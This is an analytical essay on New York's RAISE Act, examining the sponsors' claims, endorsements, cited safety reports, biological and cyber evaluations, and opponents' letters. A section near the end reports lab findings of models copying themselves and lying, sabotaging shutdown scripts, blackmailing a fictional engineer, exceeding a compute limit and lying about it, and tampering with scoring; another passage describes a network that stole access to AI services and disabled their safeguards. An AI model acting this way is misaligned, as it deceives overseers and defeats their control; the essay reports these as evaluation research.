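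On the podcast Bores answered people who thought the bill unfair to companies that publish their model weights by asking whether any information or ability should be kept from the public, such as how to make a powerful biological weapon. Anyone who accepts secrecy laws or a ban on selling nuclear weapons already accepts that there is a limit, he said, and companies would only have to declare where theirs was. He also thought the board of any public company would be comfortable adopting a policy of not causing 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Hardly anyone would disagree with that policy, and the bill's opponents mostly disputed whether its duties were a good way to carry it out.

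### Three questions about an AI worry

Bores told Labenz that he sorted concerns about AI by whether they were pessimistic or optimistic, short-term or long-term, and about a particular use of AI or the model in general. This gives eight categories, and he said that people have both worries and bills in all of them.

He called harms "short term" if they already existed, whether or not they would soon pass. His colleagues' bills on existing harms were therefore short-term and pessimistic, and some covered a single use while others covered models generally. The RAISE Act dealt with long-term harms, which he described as things that "maybe they're not here yet, maybe they are, but they're just starting". It was also pessimistic and covered the model as a whole, regardless of its use.

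One of his other bills would have protected companies from legal liability when they tested whether their own models could produce child sexual abuse material, so that they would not avoid testing for fear of prosecution. Another encouraged an industry standard for recording where an image or sound came from. According to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations*, a third bill, modeled on a California law, would make developers publish information about their training data.

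The scheme let Bores respond politely to legislators who thought bias or lost jobs mattered more, by agreeing with them and pointing to the bills that dealt with those problems. It also explains why he chose a neglected subject, although the neglect of a danger is not evidence of its size. He called himself bullish on AI in the short term and wary in the long term, a combination he considered less common than either view alone.

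The sponsors did not always separate the categories. In their May statement against the federal proposal, they warned that AI systems "can fail, discriminate, manipulate", which made sense because the proposal would have blocked many kinds of state law. But the RAISE Act, which the same statement offered as an example of smart regulation, covered little of that. In late May, Gonzalez promoted the act as part of a package of bills on discrimination, chatbots posing as licensed professionals, film jobs and landlords' use of automated decisions, and the New York State Senate (2025) listed it there by bill number. The package gave the bill more allies, some of whom had other harms in mind.

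### Learning from SB 1047

The sponsors learned how such a bill fails mainly from Governor Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047. He vetoed it despite a campaign that had attracted members of Congress and Hollywood actors, with Jane Fonda and Mark Hamill among the supporters, according to a press report copied on Longterm Wiki. Bores told Pluribus News that he had narrowed and simplified the California model.

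He also started work on the bill months before its introduction in March 2025. He told Labenz that versions had been circulating since "probably July, August" of 2024, when SB 1047 was still pending in California, and that, if he remembered correctly, he was already responding to its critics before Newsom vetoed it. The rounds of drafts with five or six AI companies and the conversations with people in New York came afterward.

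Labenz proposed one more concession, in which the state would require companies to publish a plan but do less to police what was reasonable afterward. Bores refused, saying the current text was already the compromise. He said a law that required a plan would still have to define one, or a company could publish a single sentence announcing that it was building artificial general intelligence.

The sponsors' main reassurance, which they made in City & State, was that the bill applied only to companies spending "hundreds of millions of dollars annually" on advanced systems and imposed no burden on any academic or startup. The actual threshold was $100 million in total over a company's history, which a well-funded startup could reach. Gounardes repeated the reassurance in an interview after the vote, according to *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* (Zeff, 2025) in TechCrunch.

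In May, Bores said that the AI companies were "not the enemy" and that the process was not a fight, though he expected the talks to speed up before the session ended. He also said that people with an economic incentive to oppose any regulation would certainly show up in Albany. He asked New Yorkers to email their legislators, and said that if moderate supporters held out for a perfect bill they would end up with "absolutely nothing". In *Frontier Model Safety*, a talk to an AI safety audience, he said that the window for AI safety policy was closing rapidly and also urged people to contact their state legislators directly.

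The sponsors' tone had changed by 31 July. In *Sam Altman is Right*, Gounardes (2025) joined Bores in accusing "Big Tech and venture capitalists" of spending heavily on a disinformation campaign. The legislature had passed the bill by then, and only the governor was left to persuade.

### How sure the sponsors sounded

In May the sponsors wrote that AI in the wrong hands "poses existential risks to humanity", and that this was neither hyperbole nor science fiction. In June, Gounardes used nearly the same sentence but replaced "existential" with "catastrophic". "Catastrophic" better fits a bill with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. It also suited a governor whose officials might take talk of extinction as a sign that the sponsors weren't serious. Bores had been blunter when the bill was new. MultiState quoted him as saying it just tried to "reduce the chance that AI, intentionally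 or unintentionally, kills us all".

Most of the releases are worded cautiously. Future systems "may" result in various harms, and AI "could" be used for attacks. Gounardes went further when he told Zeff that the people who know AI best "say that these risks are incredibly likely". Nothing in his office's releases supports that. The passage they repeatedly quoted from the International AI Safety Report contains the word "may" and no probability. The sponsors had good sources for the claim that informed people considered these harms possible, but Gounardes claimed that such people expected them.

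The sponsors' claim about time also went further than its source. In July and August, Gounardes's office wrote of a growing expert consensus that "the policy window to address severe risks may close soon". Its evidence was a California report on AI policy, which said that the opportunity to set up effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely", a statement that would be consistent with the opportunity lasting ten years. The office still referred to the policy window in the release that the New York State Senate published when Hochul signed the bill in December.

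The sponsors took their most specific deadline from Anthropic, writing in City & State that the company had called for regulation by April 2026 at the latest. A few weeks later, NY State of Politics' *Assemblyman Bores explains the importance of regulating AI* (2025) reported that, according to a developer, it could be too late if regulations were not in place by 2026. Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, just before the deadline as the sponsors had stated it, but the law takes effect in January 2027, eight months after that deadline.

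### What Hinton and Bengio said, and about which bill

Zeff reported on 13 June that safety advocates including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had "championed" the RAISE Act. He did not quote either man, link his statement to a letter or say when they had taken this position. Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the technology behind current models. Hinton also won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

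In their July and August releases, the sponsors wrote that "the literal godfathers of AI" had sounded the alarm about unchecked AI, but they did not name the godfathers or claim that they had endorsed the bill. The releases of 12 May and 12 June do not name them either. The only social media post linked in the August release is on Gounardes's own account. The May release links to a University of Oxford news item about experts who wanted world leaders to take AI risk more seriously, but the item dates from May 2024, ten months before the RAISE Act existed.

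In August 2024, Hinton and Bengio signed a letter to California's leaders about a different state AI bill, SB 1047. The law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed it, and the four shared it with TIME. They wrote that the next generation of AI could pose "severe risks" if companies developed it without enough care, and they called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They complained that AI systems that could cause a catastrophe faced fewer rules than sandwich shops or hairdressers.

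This letter on SB 1047 can be read as support for the RAISE Act or as a reason to think it too weak. The two bills shared many aims, but SB 1047 included outside audits and whistleblower protections, and the RAISE Act had neither when it passed. If SB 1047 was the bare minimum, the RAISE Act fell below it. Hinton and Bengio could still have preferred a weak law to no law, as many supporters of the bill did. Zeff's report is credible, but it gives little evidence about which parts of the bill either man liked, whether he had read the final version, or whether he wanted Hochul to sign it unchanged. If either of them wrote to her, the letter should be in the bill jacket.

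The "godfathers" of AI did not all agree. The nickname usually includes LeCun, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Labenz, introducing Bores, said that even Turing Award winners' forecasts ranged from an AI utopia to human extinction. The sponsors did not mention this disagreement in their releases.

### Who else campaigned

The groups that publicly backed the bill were mostly advocacy organizations. Encode AI, which began as a youth movement and had co-sponsored SB 1047, supported it before and after the vote. Its vice president of public policy, Adam Billen, compared the bill with the handling of social media in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said lawmakers had passed no significant legislation on social media despite the harms. His argument was that they had waited for proof of harm, and by then it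 was hard to act. The comparison does not show whether AI models will cause a mass-casualty event, because the harms of social media are of another kind.

Accountable Tech (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said that it and youth activists from across the country had supported the bill, and urged Hochul to sign it. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, was more reserved. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #57* described the RAISE Act sympathetically but did not explicitly endorse it. The newsletter called the bill potentially the most significant state AI legislation in the country, and explained that its exemptions focused the burden on the few firms able to cause catastrophic harm.

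Pluribus News also reported that labor unions, youth safety groups and privacy advocates supported the AI bills as a package. In the autumn, while Hochul's decision was pending, Wayne Spence, who led the Public Employees Federation, a union of state workers, backed the RAISE Act specifically. In *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, published in The Buffalo News, Bores and Spence (2025) wrote that AI had clear benefits but, left unchecked, created risks that no one should have to shoulder. The state's main labor federation posted the article on its website.

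The largest late appeal came from more than 150 parents, who wrote to Hochul on 12 December, a week before she signed the act, asking her to sign it without changes (Field, 2025, *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*, The Verge). Two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project, organized the letter. In the text, which the Tech Oversight Project (2025) published, the parents wrote that some of them had lost children to the harms of AI chatbots and social media. They also described aggressive lobbying by some of the world's largest AI companies "against even the most basic AI safety requirements".

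These parents had more direct experience of harm from technology than anyone else who wrote about the bill, but the RAISE Act would not have addressed what had happened to them. A chatbot that encourages one child to harm himself does not create or use a weapon, and one death is far below the bill's threshold. Labenz had remarked in May that the bill stayed out of people's personal relationships with AI, and Bores had agreed. New York dealt with companion chatbots in a separate law, part of the budget that Hochul signed that month. The letter still helped the sponsors because it showed Hochul that a veto or a heavy rewrite would anger people whom politicians do not want to be seen opposing.

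The Petition Site's *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act* cites polling that puts New Yorkers' support for the bill's "goals" at 84 percent, though people can share those goals without liking the bill's text.

There is little sign of support from people inside the AI companies. None of the four releases from May to August cites a company that endorsed the bill, or a current or former employee who did. The sponsors quoted company leaders only on the dangers of AI. In July they built a release around a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant" and that the world was not taking the company's warnings seriously. The sponsors wrote that "Altman and other AI leaders are making the case for us," but they offered no evidence that he wanted this bill.

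Anthropic is the clearest example of the gap. The sponsors used its warning about a closing window as main evidence, and its statement that states might have to act seems to apply directly to New York. Yet its co-founder Jack Clark wrote the day after the vote that the company had not reached an official position on the act, and worried it was too broad and might put smaller companies at risk. Gounardes told Zeff that this criticism "misses the mark".

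### No sign of a hearing

The bill's logs record no public hearing on the RAISE Act, where experts could have testified and taken questions from legislators. LegiPlex's *Andrew Gounardes 2025-2026 Regular Session* shows the Senate bill going to committee on 27 March and passing on 12 June, with nothing in between. The Open States logs list committee referrals and votes but no hearing. Experts may still have testified, since such logs track a bill's movements and might not reflect a committee hearing on AI in general. But nobody involved seems to have mentioned such testimony, and the sponsors would have had good reason to quote it.

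Legislators had the sponsor's memo, the outside groups' memos and letters, and the published reports that Bores and Gounardes quoted. They could also attend the May news conference, where Gonzalez appeared with lawmakers and supporters. Bores, who had a computer science degree, could explain the terms himself. The AI companies commented on his drafts in private, so their engineers' and lawyers' views reached the other members mainly through him or through lobbyists.

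The podcast was the closest the bill came to a public examination before the vote. Labenz had tested AI models for dangerous abilities, and he called himself a sort of red teamer of the bill, looking for its weak points. For more than an hour and a half he asked about distillation, auditors' independence, internal use and small risks of enormous harm. Some of his questions were better than a committee might have asked. But he supported the bill, said it was "not really all that much to ask", and had only its author to question. No biologist explained how much a model could help someone make a pathogen, and no company lawyer had to say under questioning which duties were truly unworkable. When members questioned Bores on the floor on 12 June, the text was three days old and could no longer be amended.

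The lack of testimony made the endorsements more important. A legislator with a few days and hundreds of other bills to consider could not easily judge a claim about biological weapons, but she could see which researchers were worried.

### What an eminent name can tell a legislator

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories. The organizers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts took those risks seriously.

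Hinton and Bengio's concern about catastrophic AI is useful evidence for a member of the New York Assembly. They helped to invent the technology and had more to gain professionally from optimism, which shows that the worry is not limited to cranks and science fiction fans. Their concern is a good reason to read the reports and to listen to a colleague like Bores, and it makes dismissing the subject harder to justify.

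The statement gives no probability of catastrophe, so two people could sign it while one thought the chance was 1 percent and the other thought it was 50 percent. A list of signatories also leaves out everyone who refused to sign, so it cannot show how opinion in the field divides. A legislator weighing a small risk of a huge disaster against the cost of compliance would need at least a rough idea of the size of that risk, which the endorsements don't provide.

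The researchers' names are even weaker evidence about the bill's text. Knowing how neural networks learn does not qualify someone to judge whether a published protocol will change a company's behavior, how a court will interpret "unreasonable risk", or whether 72 hours is a sensible deadline. Those are questions for lawyers, regulators and people who have run safety programs in other industries, and the sponsors did not cite such people in support of the RAISE Act's specific rules.

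The R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, published a joint letter of May 2025 in which a group of associations opposed to the RAISE Act complained that its proponents had "not demonstrated" that the new structure would meaningfully advance AI safety. The complaint was accurate, but nobody could have shown how well such a law worked, because no American state had one in force. Bores answered that states are where the country tries out such laws.

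## The scientific assessments and company reports the sponsors cited

Bores and Gounardes repeatedly quoted a small set of documents, all publicly available online. The originals mostly gave ranges, conditions and dissenting views, which the sponsors cut down to a sentence or a phrase. Press releases have to shorten their sources, but some of these short versions would have given readers a wrong idea of the danger. The sponsors were least careful with their examples of real misuse.

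### The International AI Safety Report

The sponsors' main scientific source was the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which countries at the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park had agreed to support. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and 96 experts contributed. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. The British government ran the secretariat but left the content to the writers, who reviewed existing research and recommended no policies. The advisers included Hinton and Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan and another contributor, Sayash Kapoor, wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book skeptical of many claims about AI.

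The sponsors described the report as "led by a panel of expert advisors", but Bengio led it, and TechCrunch had named him as a backer of the bill. His support and the report were therefore not fully independent of each other, although the report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent its chair's views.

In the release that the New York State Senate published on 12 June, Gounardes's office wrote that the report had warned about what "near-future AI systems" may bring, and quoted a list: large labor market impacts, "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks", and society losing control over AI. The list is word for word from the report's key findings, but the sponsors added "near-future". The report introduced the list by saying that evidence of these risks was "gradually emerging" as AI became more capable. It added that experts disagreed about that evidence. Some thought the risks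 were decades away, and others thought AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years.

The report's longer passages were more cautious still. They described a broad consensus that current AI lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. Opinions about the next several years ranged from "implausible" to "likely". Many economists expected new jobs to offset some or all of the job losses. AI could handle hacking tasks of low and medium complexity, but it was unclear whether this would help attackers more than defenders.

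The sponsors wrote only that AI "may" bring these harms, but they gave the impression that the experts agreed the harms could happen soon. Timing was one of the points on which the experts were most divided, and it was the sponsors' main reason for acting in 2025.

The sponsors' releases never quoted a passage in the report that would have served them better. The report described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures taken early, on limited evidence, might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make it too late to act. This is close to the case for the RAISE Act, and it includes the main objection.

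The writers finished on 5 December 2024, but Bengio had to add a note before publication about o3, a new OpenAI model that scored much better in programming and science. He wrote that nothing yet confirmed or ruled out major new risks from it. Because yearly reports were too infrequent to keep up with developments, his team issued the first of a series of shorter updates, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in October 2025. It covered new problems in biological risk, cybersecurity and human oversight of AI. When Hochul signed the bill two months later, the sponsors' release still quoted the January list.

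The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) has a section on each risk in that list and still groups them as "emerging". It drops the 2025 edition's separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The sponsors had chosen their four risks from a much longer list, and the 2026 edition gives those four more prominence.

### Plans for biological weapons

The sponsors made two specific claims about biological weapons, and both rested on tests that OpenAI had run on its own models. Bores and Gounardes made one of them in City & State, where they wrote that the Safety Report had identified a model whose plans for such weapons were "rated superior to plans generated by experts with a PhD 72% of the time". The model was OpenAI's o1, and the Safety Report took the figure from OpenAI.

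Evaluators preferred the model's plan to an expert's 72 percent of the time. If they could not tell the two kinds of plan apart, they would have chosen the model's about half the time, so this is a clear preference for the model. The figure measures how good a plan looks on paper to someone who knows the field, not the chance that anyone could carry it out successfully.

Just after the 72 percent figure, the *International AI Safety Report* noted that OpenAI had not assessed whether o1 was useful to novices. It also said that making and using a biological weapon still takes expertise, materials and skilled physical work, so a novice with a good plan might not be able to follow it. The sponsors quoted the figure and the finding that the plans contained details evaluators could not find online, but they left out both caveats.

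According to the report, earlier models, including GPT-4, had produced plans no better than people could put together from the internet. Evaluators preferred o1's laboratory instructions to those of PhD scientists 80 percent of the time, up from 55 percent for GPT-4. But o1 often omitted safety information, such as a warning that a step would produce something explosive. Nobody had published a test of novices doing laboratory work with a model's help, and the report said this left the credibility of the risk in "substantial debate".

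The sponsors' other claim came from a system card, which describes the tests a developer ran on a new model. OpenAI (2025) published the card for o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025. The sponsors quoted it in May and June, saying that the latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices.

OpenAI based these conclusions mainly on four tests. For some of them, it used "helpful-only" versions of the models, which it had trained to answer even unsafe requests, to see what information the models could provide when they did not refuse.

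| Test | Task | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Written answers on five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release | None given | Helpful-only versions scored above 20% at every stage |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, some using images | Average score of 40% | All models scored higher, including the older GPT-4o |
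| Protocol repair | 108 open questions on how to fix laboratory procedures with serious errors | 19 PhD scientists, with a median of 42% and a consensus score of 54% | Only a helpful-only o3 with web access beat the median, and none beat the consensus |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things people learn mainly by doing the work | 63% for a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile, 80% for the consensus | o3 and o4-mini beat 63%, and none beat 80% |

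These tests all used questions and answers, and none involved novices or lab work. In the long-form test, the versions OpenAI was about to release consistently refused the questions on operational planning. OpenAI warned that its scores might understate what the models could do with better prompting. It also said that the protocol test used published questions, so the models might have learned some answers from online discussion.

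The sponsors left out OpenAI's explanation that the risk from helping experts was "limited" because experts already knew a great deal, although the ability might be an early sign of later developments. They also dropped "meaningfully" from its statement about novices. The models had not reached High, the level in OpenAI's safety framework at which a model could give novices that kind of help, but OpenAI expected later models to reach it "in the near future".

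The sponsors fairly represented what OpenAI said about novices, since "on the cusp" means that something has not happened yet. Their statement about experts was more misleading, because it presented the help to experts as a danger in itself, while OpenAI had presented it mainly as a warning about what might come. OpenAI's own account is also hard to weigh, because the company had some reason to play down its product's dangers, but saying that a model is almost too capable also advertises it.

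OpenAI's forecast was accurate about its own decisions. Six days after the legislature's vote, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported the company's warning and noted that Anthropic had activated extra precautions when it released Claude 4 in May. In July, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company chose to treat a new model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that threshold.

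That evidence had to come from laboratories. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* described plans to measure how well novices did on harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. In February 2026, researchers published a randomized laboratory trial of this general kind and found no significant gain for novices who used models from mid-2025. Those models were from o3's generation or slightly later, so the result counts against the idea that o3 was about to make amateurs dangerous. However, the trial could have missed a small gain, and its result does not cover later models.

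Bores also argued more generally to CNBC that the same abilities that might let AI cure diseases would let it build a biological weapon, and TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* repeated the argument. The Safety Report supports him with examples such as a chemical design tool meant to reduce toxicity, which researchers used instead to increase it. But some of its most striking cases involve specialized tools. One, EVEscape, predicted 66 percent of the coronavirus variants that later became dominant, compared with 17 percent for earlier models. Such tools take far less than 10^26 operations to train, so the RAISE Act would not have covered them.

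### Surveillance, scams and a "cybercrime network"

The sponsors wrote in both May and June that people had used American AI models for "citizen surveillance in China", for scams originating in Cambodia and as part of a "global cybercrime network". These were their only examples of misuse that had already happened. Each example links to a real case, but the wording describes two of them poorly.

For the surveillance claim, the sponsors linked to a New York Times story, *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* (Metz, 2025), about a finding that OpenAI detailed in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose operators were probably in China. They had used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool and to fix its code. According to the pitches, the tool collected posts from sites such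 as X, Facebook and Reddit and looked for calls to attend human rights protests. The operators claimed to have sent the results to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

So the supposed targets were largely outside China. OpenAI could not verify the operators' claims and did not know whether anyone had deployed the code. The tool did not seem to run on OpenAI's models. The model named most often in the code was a small version of Llama, which Meta publishes for anyone to download, so the sponsors were right that an American model was involved. But a model of that size takes far less than 10^26 operations to train, so the RAISE Act would not have covered it. An accurate summary might have worried New Yorkers more, since the pitches described spying on protesters in American cities.

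The Cambodian case fits the sponsors' description. Scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate chats with their victims, and sometimes to write replies in the voice of a flirtatious young woman. They looked for men over 40, often in the medical professions, and tended to start conversations under posts about golf. Later, the "woman" would mention how well her investments were doing. Payments of thousands of dollars came up in some conversations, though OpenAI could not see whether anyone had paid. Other targets saw through the scam or told the scammers to go away.

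The phrase "global cybercrime network" comes from Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Members of the network, which Microsoft called Storm-2139, used customers' login credentials that had leaked onto the public internet to get into AI services, including Microsoft's own. They then disabled the safeguards and resold the access. The buyers mostly made sexual images, often of celebrities. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024 and later named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

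This was a crime with victims, and Microsoft did use that phrase. But the sponsors put it right after a sentence about hacking and biological attacks without saying what the network did, so most readers would have pictured people breaking into banks or hospitals. The bill would not have treated the images as critical harm. It would probably not have required a report of the stolen access either, because an incident counted only if it showed an increased risk of critical harm.

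The sponsors did not mention another case in OpenAI's report that bears more directly on cyberattacks. Accounts that may have belonged to North Korean hackers had asked ChatGPT for help with intrusion tools and phishing emails. OpenAI found that the model had either refused or given them nothing new.

The pattern was much the same a year later. OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that the people it caught typically combined AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. The full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes another romance scam from Cambodia, a fake dating agency for young Indonesian men that used both manual prompts and an automated chatbot. These cases are good evidence that criminals adopt AI quickly, but they do little to support a law about events that kill or seriously injure 100 people. The sponsors offered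 no case close to that scale.

### Cyberattacks

The sponsors warned of "devastating cyberattacks", but tests from spring 2025 only modestly supported this warning. OpenAI did not rate o3 as High in cybersecurity. It tested the model on hacking puzzles like those in student competitions. With 12 attempts at each, o3 solved 89 percent of the high school puzzles, 68 percent of the college ones and 59 percent of the professional ones. OpenAI also built a copy of a small online store's network and asked its models to break in and steal data. None succeeded on their own or with hints, though the newest models did when OpenAI gave them part of the solution as working code.

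An outside firm, Pattern Labs, also tested o3. The model solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It sometimes treated a small setback as total failure and abandoned its whole plan. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would be only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

Models' cybersecurity abilities changed faster than anything else the sponsors had warned about. In September 2026 OpenAI said that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High and the top of the scale. OpenAI had gone from a model below High to one at Critical in less than a year and a half. Anthropic reported a similar jump. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic said its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in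 every major operating system and browser. Both companies were judging their own products, but the abilities they described also bring them serious disadvantages.

The sponsors' sentence about cyberattacks therefore went beyond its supporting evidence in 2025, but it looks much better supported now. Their bill addressed less of the problem than the sentence suggested, because it covered only attacks that a model carried out largely by itself.

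### Models that copied themselves, resisted shutdown and made threats

In City & State, the sponsors described an experiment by Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models for deception. They wrote that models Apollo had told to pursue a goal at all costs would try to copy themselves to new servers and lie about it if they expected to be shut down. This is one of the article's more careful sentences because it specifies that the setting was a laboratory and that the models had been told to put the goal first. But the sponsors did not mention that Apollo saw the behavior only in some runs, and not in every model.

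Apollo used the same method to test o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI explained in the system card that Apollo gives a model a goal and "strongly nudges" it to follow that goal. The two models scored lower than the older o1 on these tests, and Apollo thought they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

Bores also spoke of models that resisted shutdown and blackmailed their developers. Such remarks draw on two well-known experiments from May 2025. In the shutdown experiment, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of simple math problems, warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished, and explicitly told them to allow this. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script anyway. When Palisade left out the instruction to allow shutdown, o3 sabotaged the script in 79 runs.

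Anthropic ran the blackmail test on its own model, Claude Opus 4, and published the result in the model's system card. The model played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge, also fictional, was having an affair. In 84 percent of runs it threatened to reveal the affair, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values.

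A skeptical legislator could fairly have objected that the scenario was contrived. Anthropic put evidence of the engineer's affair in the inbox and deliberately left the model little choice except to threaten the engineer or accept replacement. The company reported that the model preferred milder methods, such as pleading by email, when they were available. The 84 percent rate in this scenario therefore does not show how often, if ever, a chatbot at work would threaten someone.

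The objection is weaker against other results in the same OpenAI card. In one Apollo test that resembled ordinary office work, the model had 100 credits of computing time, too few for an urgent job, and orders not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500. When a system administrator asked about it, the model said that it had stayed within the original limit and made up another explanation. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1 percent of its attempts at tasks. In one set of 24 attempts at speeding up a program, it succeeded in tampering with the scoring 5 times, for instance by changing the timer. METR had not told it to win by any means necessary. METR did not think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk either, but it thought the results showed a need for better testing.

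Although the behavior was rare, these findings mattered for the RAISE Act because the bill required developers to test whether a model could evade control. Scenarios that leave a model few options are a reasonable way to look for such behavior, because a company can hardly wait for it to happen naturally, but they can't show how often it happens in the real world. TechRepublic repeated, as a reason for urgency, a claim that models had prevented their own shutdown despite explicit instructions. The claim is true of Palisade's experiment, but a reader would probably not guess that the models did this in 7 out of 100 runs on a math test. The argument no longer depended on invented settings after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation.

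### Anthropic's eighteen months

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, from 31 October 2024, is a policy argument by a company that sells AI models. It asked governments to act on AI policy "in the next eighteen months" and said that the window for preventing risks was closing fast. The sponsors correctly counted forward to April 2026, but they made Anthropic's appeal sound more like a deadline by writing "implement" where Anthropic had written "take action" and by adding "at the latest".

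Anthropic based its case for urgency mostly on general test scores. The best score on a set of real software problems had risen from about 2 percent to 49 percent in a year. The top score on a set of hard science questions had risen from 38.8 to 77.3 percent, close to the human experts' 81.2. Anthropic was more guarded about dangerous abilities, writing that the extra help a leading model gave with weapons, compared with ordinary software and internet tools, was "still relatively small", though growing rapidly. It also wrote that it did not know exactly when the real dangers would arrive.

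The sponsors quoted none of that. They represented Anthropic's view of the states' role more accurately. Anthropic preferred a federal law but feared that Congress would be too slow, and it wanted state laws as a backstop. The sponsors quoted the fear and the backstop but not the preference. This omission mattered little because Bores openly shared that preference. Anthropic also mentioned that a federal law could displace state laws, which was less helpful to a state senator arguing for one.

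Anthropic also had an interest in the kind of law it recommended. It offered its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan that ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities, as a prototype for legislation. Complying with a law on that model would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. Anthropic's argument might still be correct, and the company was asking for rules on itself, but the sponsors presented the argument simply as a warning from an insider.

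By 2026, Anthropic wanted governments to be able to block dangerous deployments and said that transparency alone was no longer enough, The Next Web reported. In a policy framework, the company said that Congress should not displace state law unless it passed a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures. The sponsors had used an Anthropic post from late 2024 to argue that there was no time to wait. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that in 2023 and 2024 the exact form of the risks, and the best ways to test for them, had been unclear, so laws written ahead of time ran a high risk of being ineffective. His account suggests that the company was still weighing the risk of acting too early when it published the post.

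### The California report

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy came out on 17 June 2025, five days after the vote, so it could not have influenced the result. Governor Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice on regulating advanced AI after he vetoed SB 1047, and they wrote the report in response. By the time the sponsors cited it, the person they most needed to persuade was Governor Hochul, a Democrat like Newsom, so a report he had requested was a sensible one to cite.

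In July, Gounardes used the report to support his claim of a growing consensus that time was short, though one report can't show that a consensus is growing. His office called it "one recent report" without naming California, and Gounardes did the same in August, so readers could find the source only by following the link.

The sponsors left out a recommendation that would have been more useful to people who wanted a strong law. The California experts wanted independent checks on companies as well as transparency, and MultiState quoted them as calling both "essential" for aligning commercial incentives with the public's interests. The sponsors had taken the outside audit out of the New York bill eight days before the report appeared, and quoting the recommendation would have invited Hochul's staff to ask why.

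The 19 December signing release on the New York State Senate page lists the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk among the things developers must describe in their plans. This is closer to the California recommendation than anything in the June text, though a company can describe its use of outside assessors without submitting to an audit.

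## Objections from companies, trade groups and policy analysts

The bill's opponents rarely discussed the test results that the sponsors quoted. Most said they wanted AI to be safe but argued that this bill was a bad way to achieve that. Some of their objections fit the text that passed much better than others did.

### Who objected, and to which version

Eight organizations, including the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), and one analyst in a personal capacity signed the joint letter of 12 May, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). On 29 May about thirty investors, ten of them from the firm Union Square Ventures, wrote to the legislature's leaders. Their letter appears in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025).

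The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, sent legislators a memo opposing three AI bills, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) followed on 9 June. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, sent a letter the next day. Its members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, according to IAPP.

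On 17 June, after the vote, NetChoice and CCIA asked Hochul to veto the bill. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for the city's technology companies, said the next day that the RAISE Act and other new bills would "squander" the state's lead in AI. According to The National Law Review, Bores claimed on 13 June that Andreessen Horowitz had been phoning legislators to rally opposition.

The largest AI companies mostly left the public argument to these groups. OpenAI, Google and Meta did not answer Zeff's request for comment. Jack Clark of Anthropic commented on X, but said his company had no official position. The companies' own objections are therefore hard to determine.

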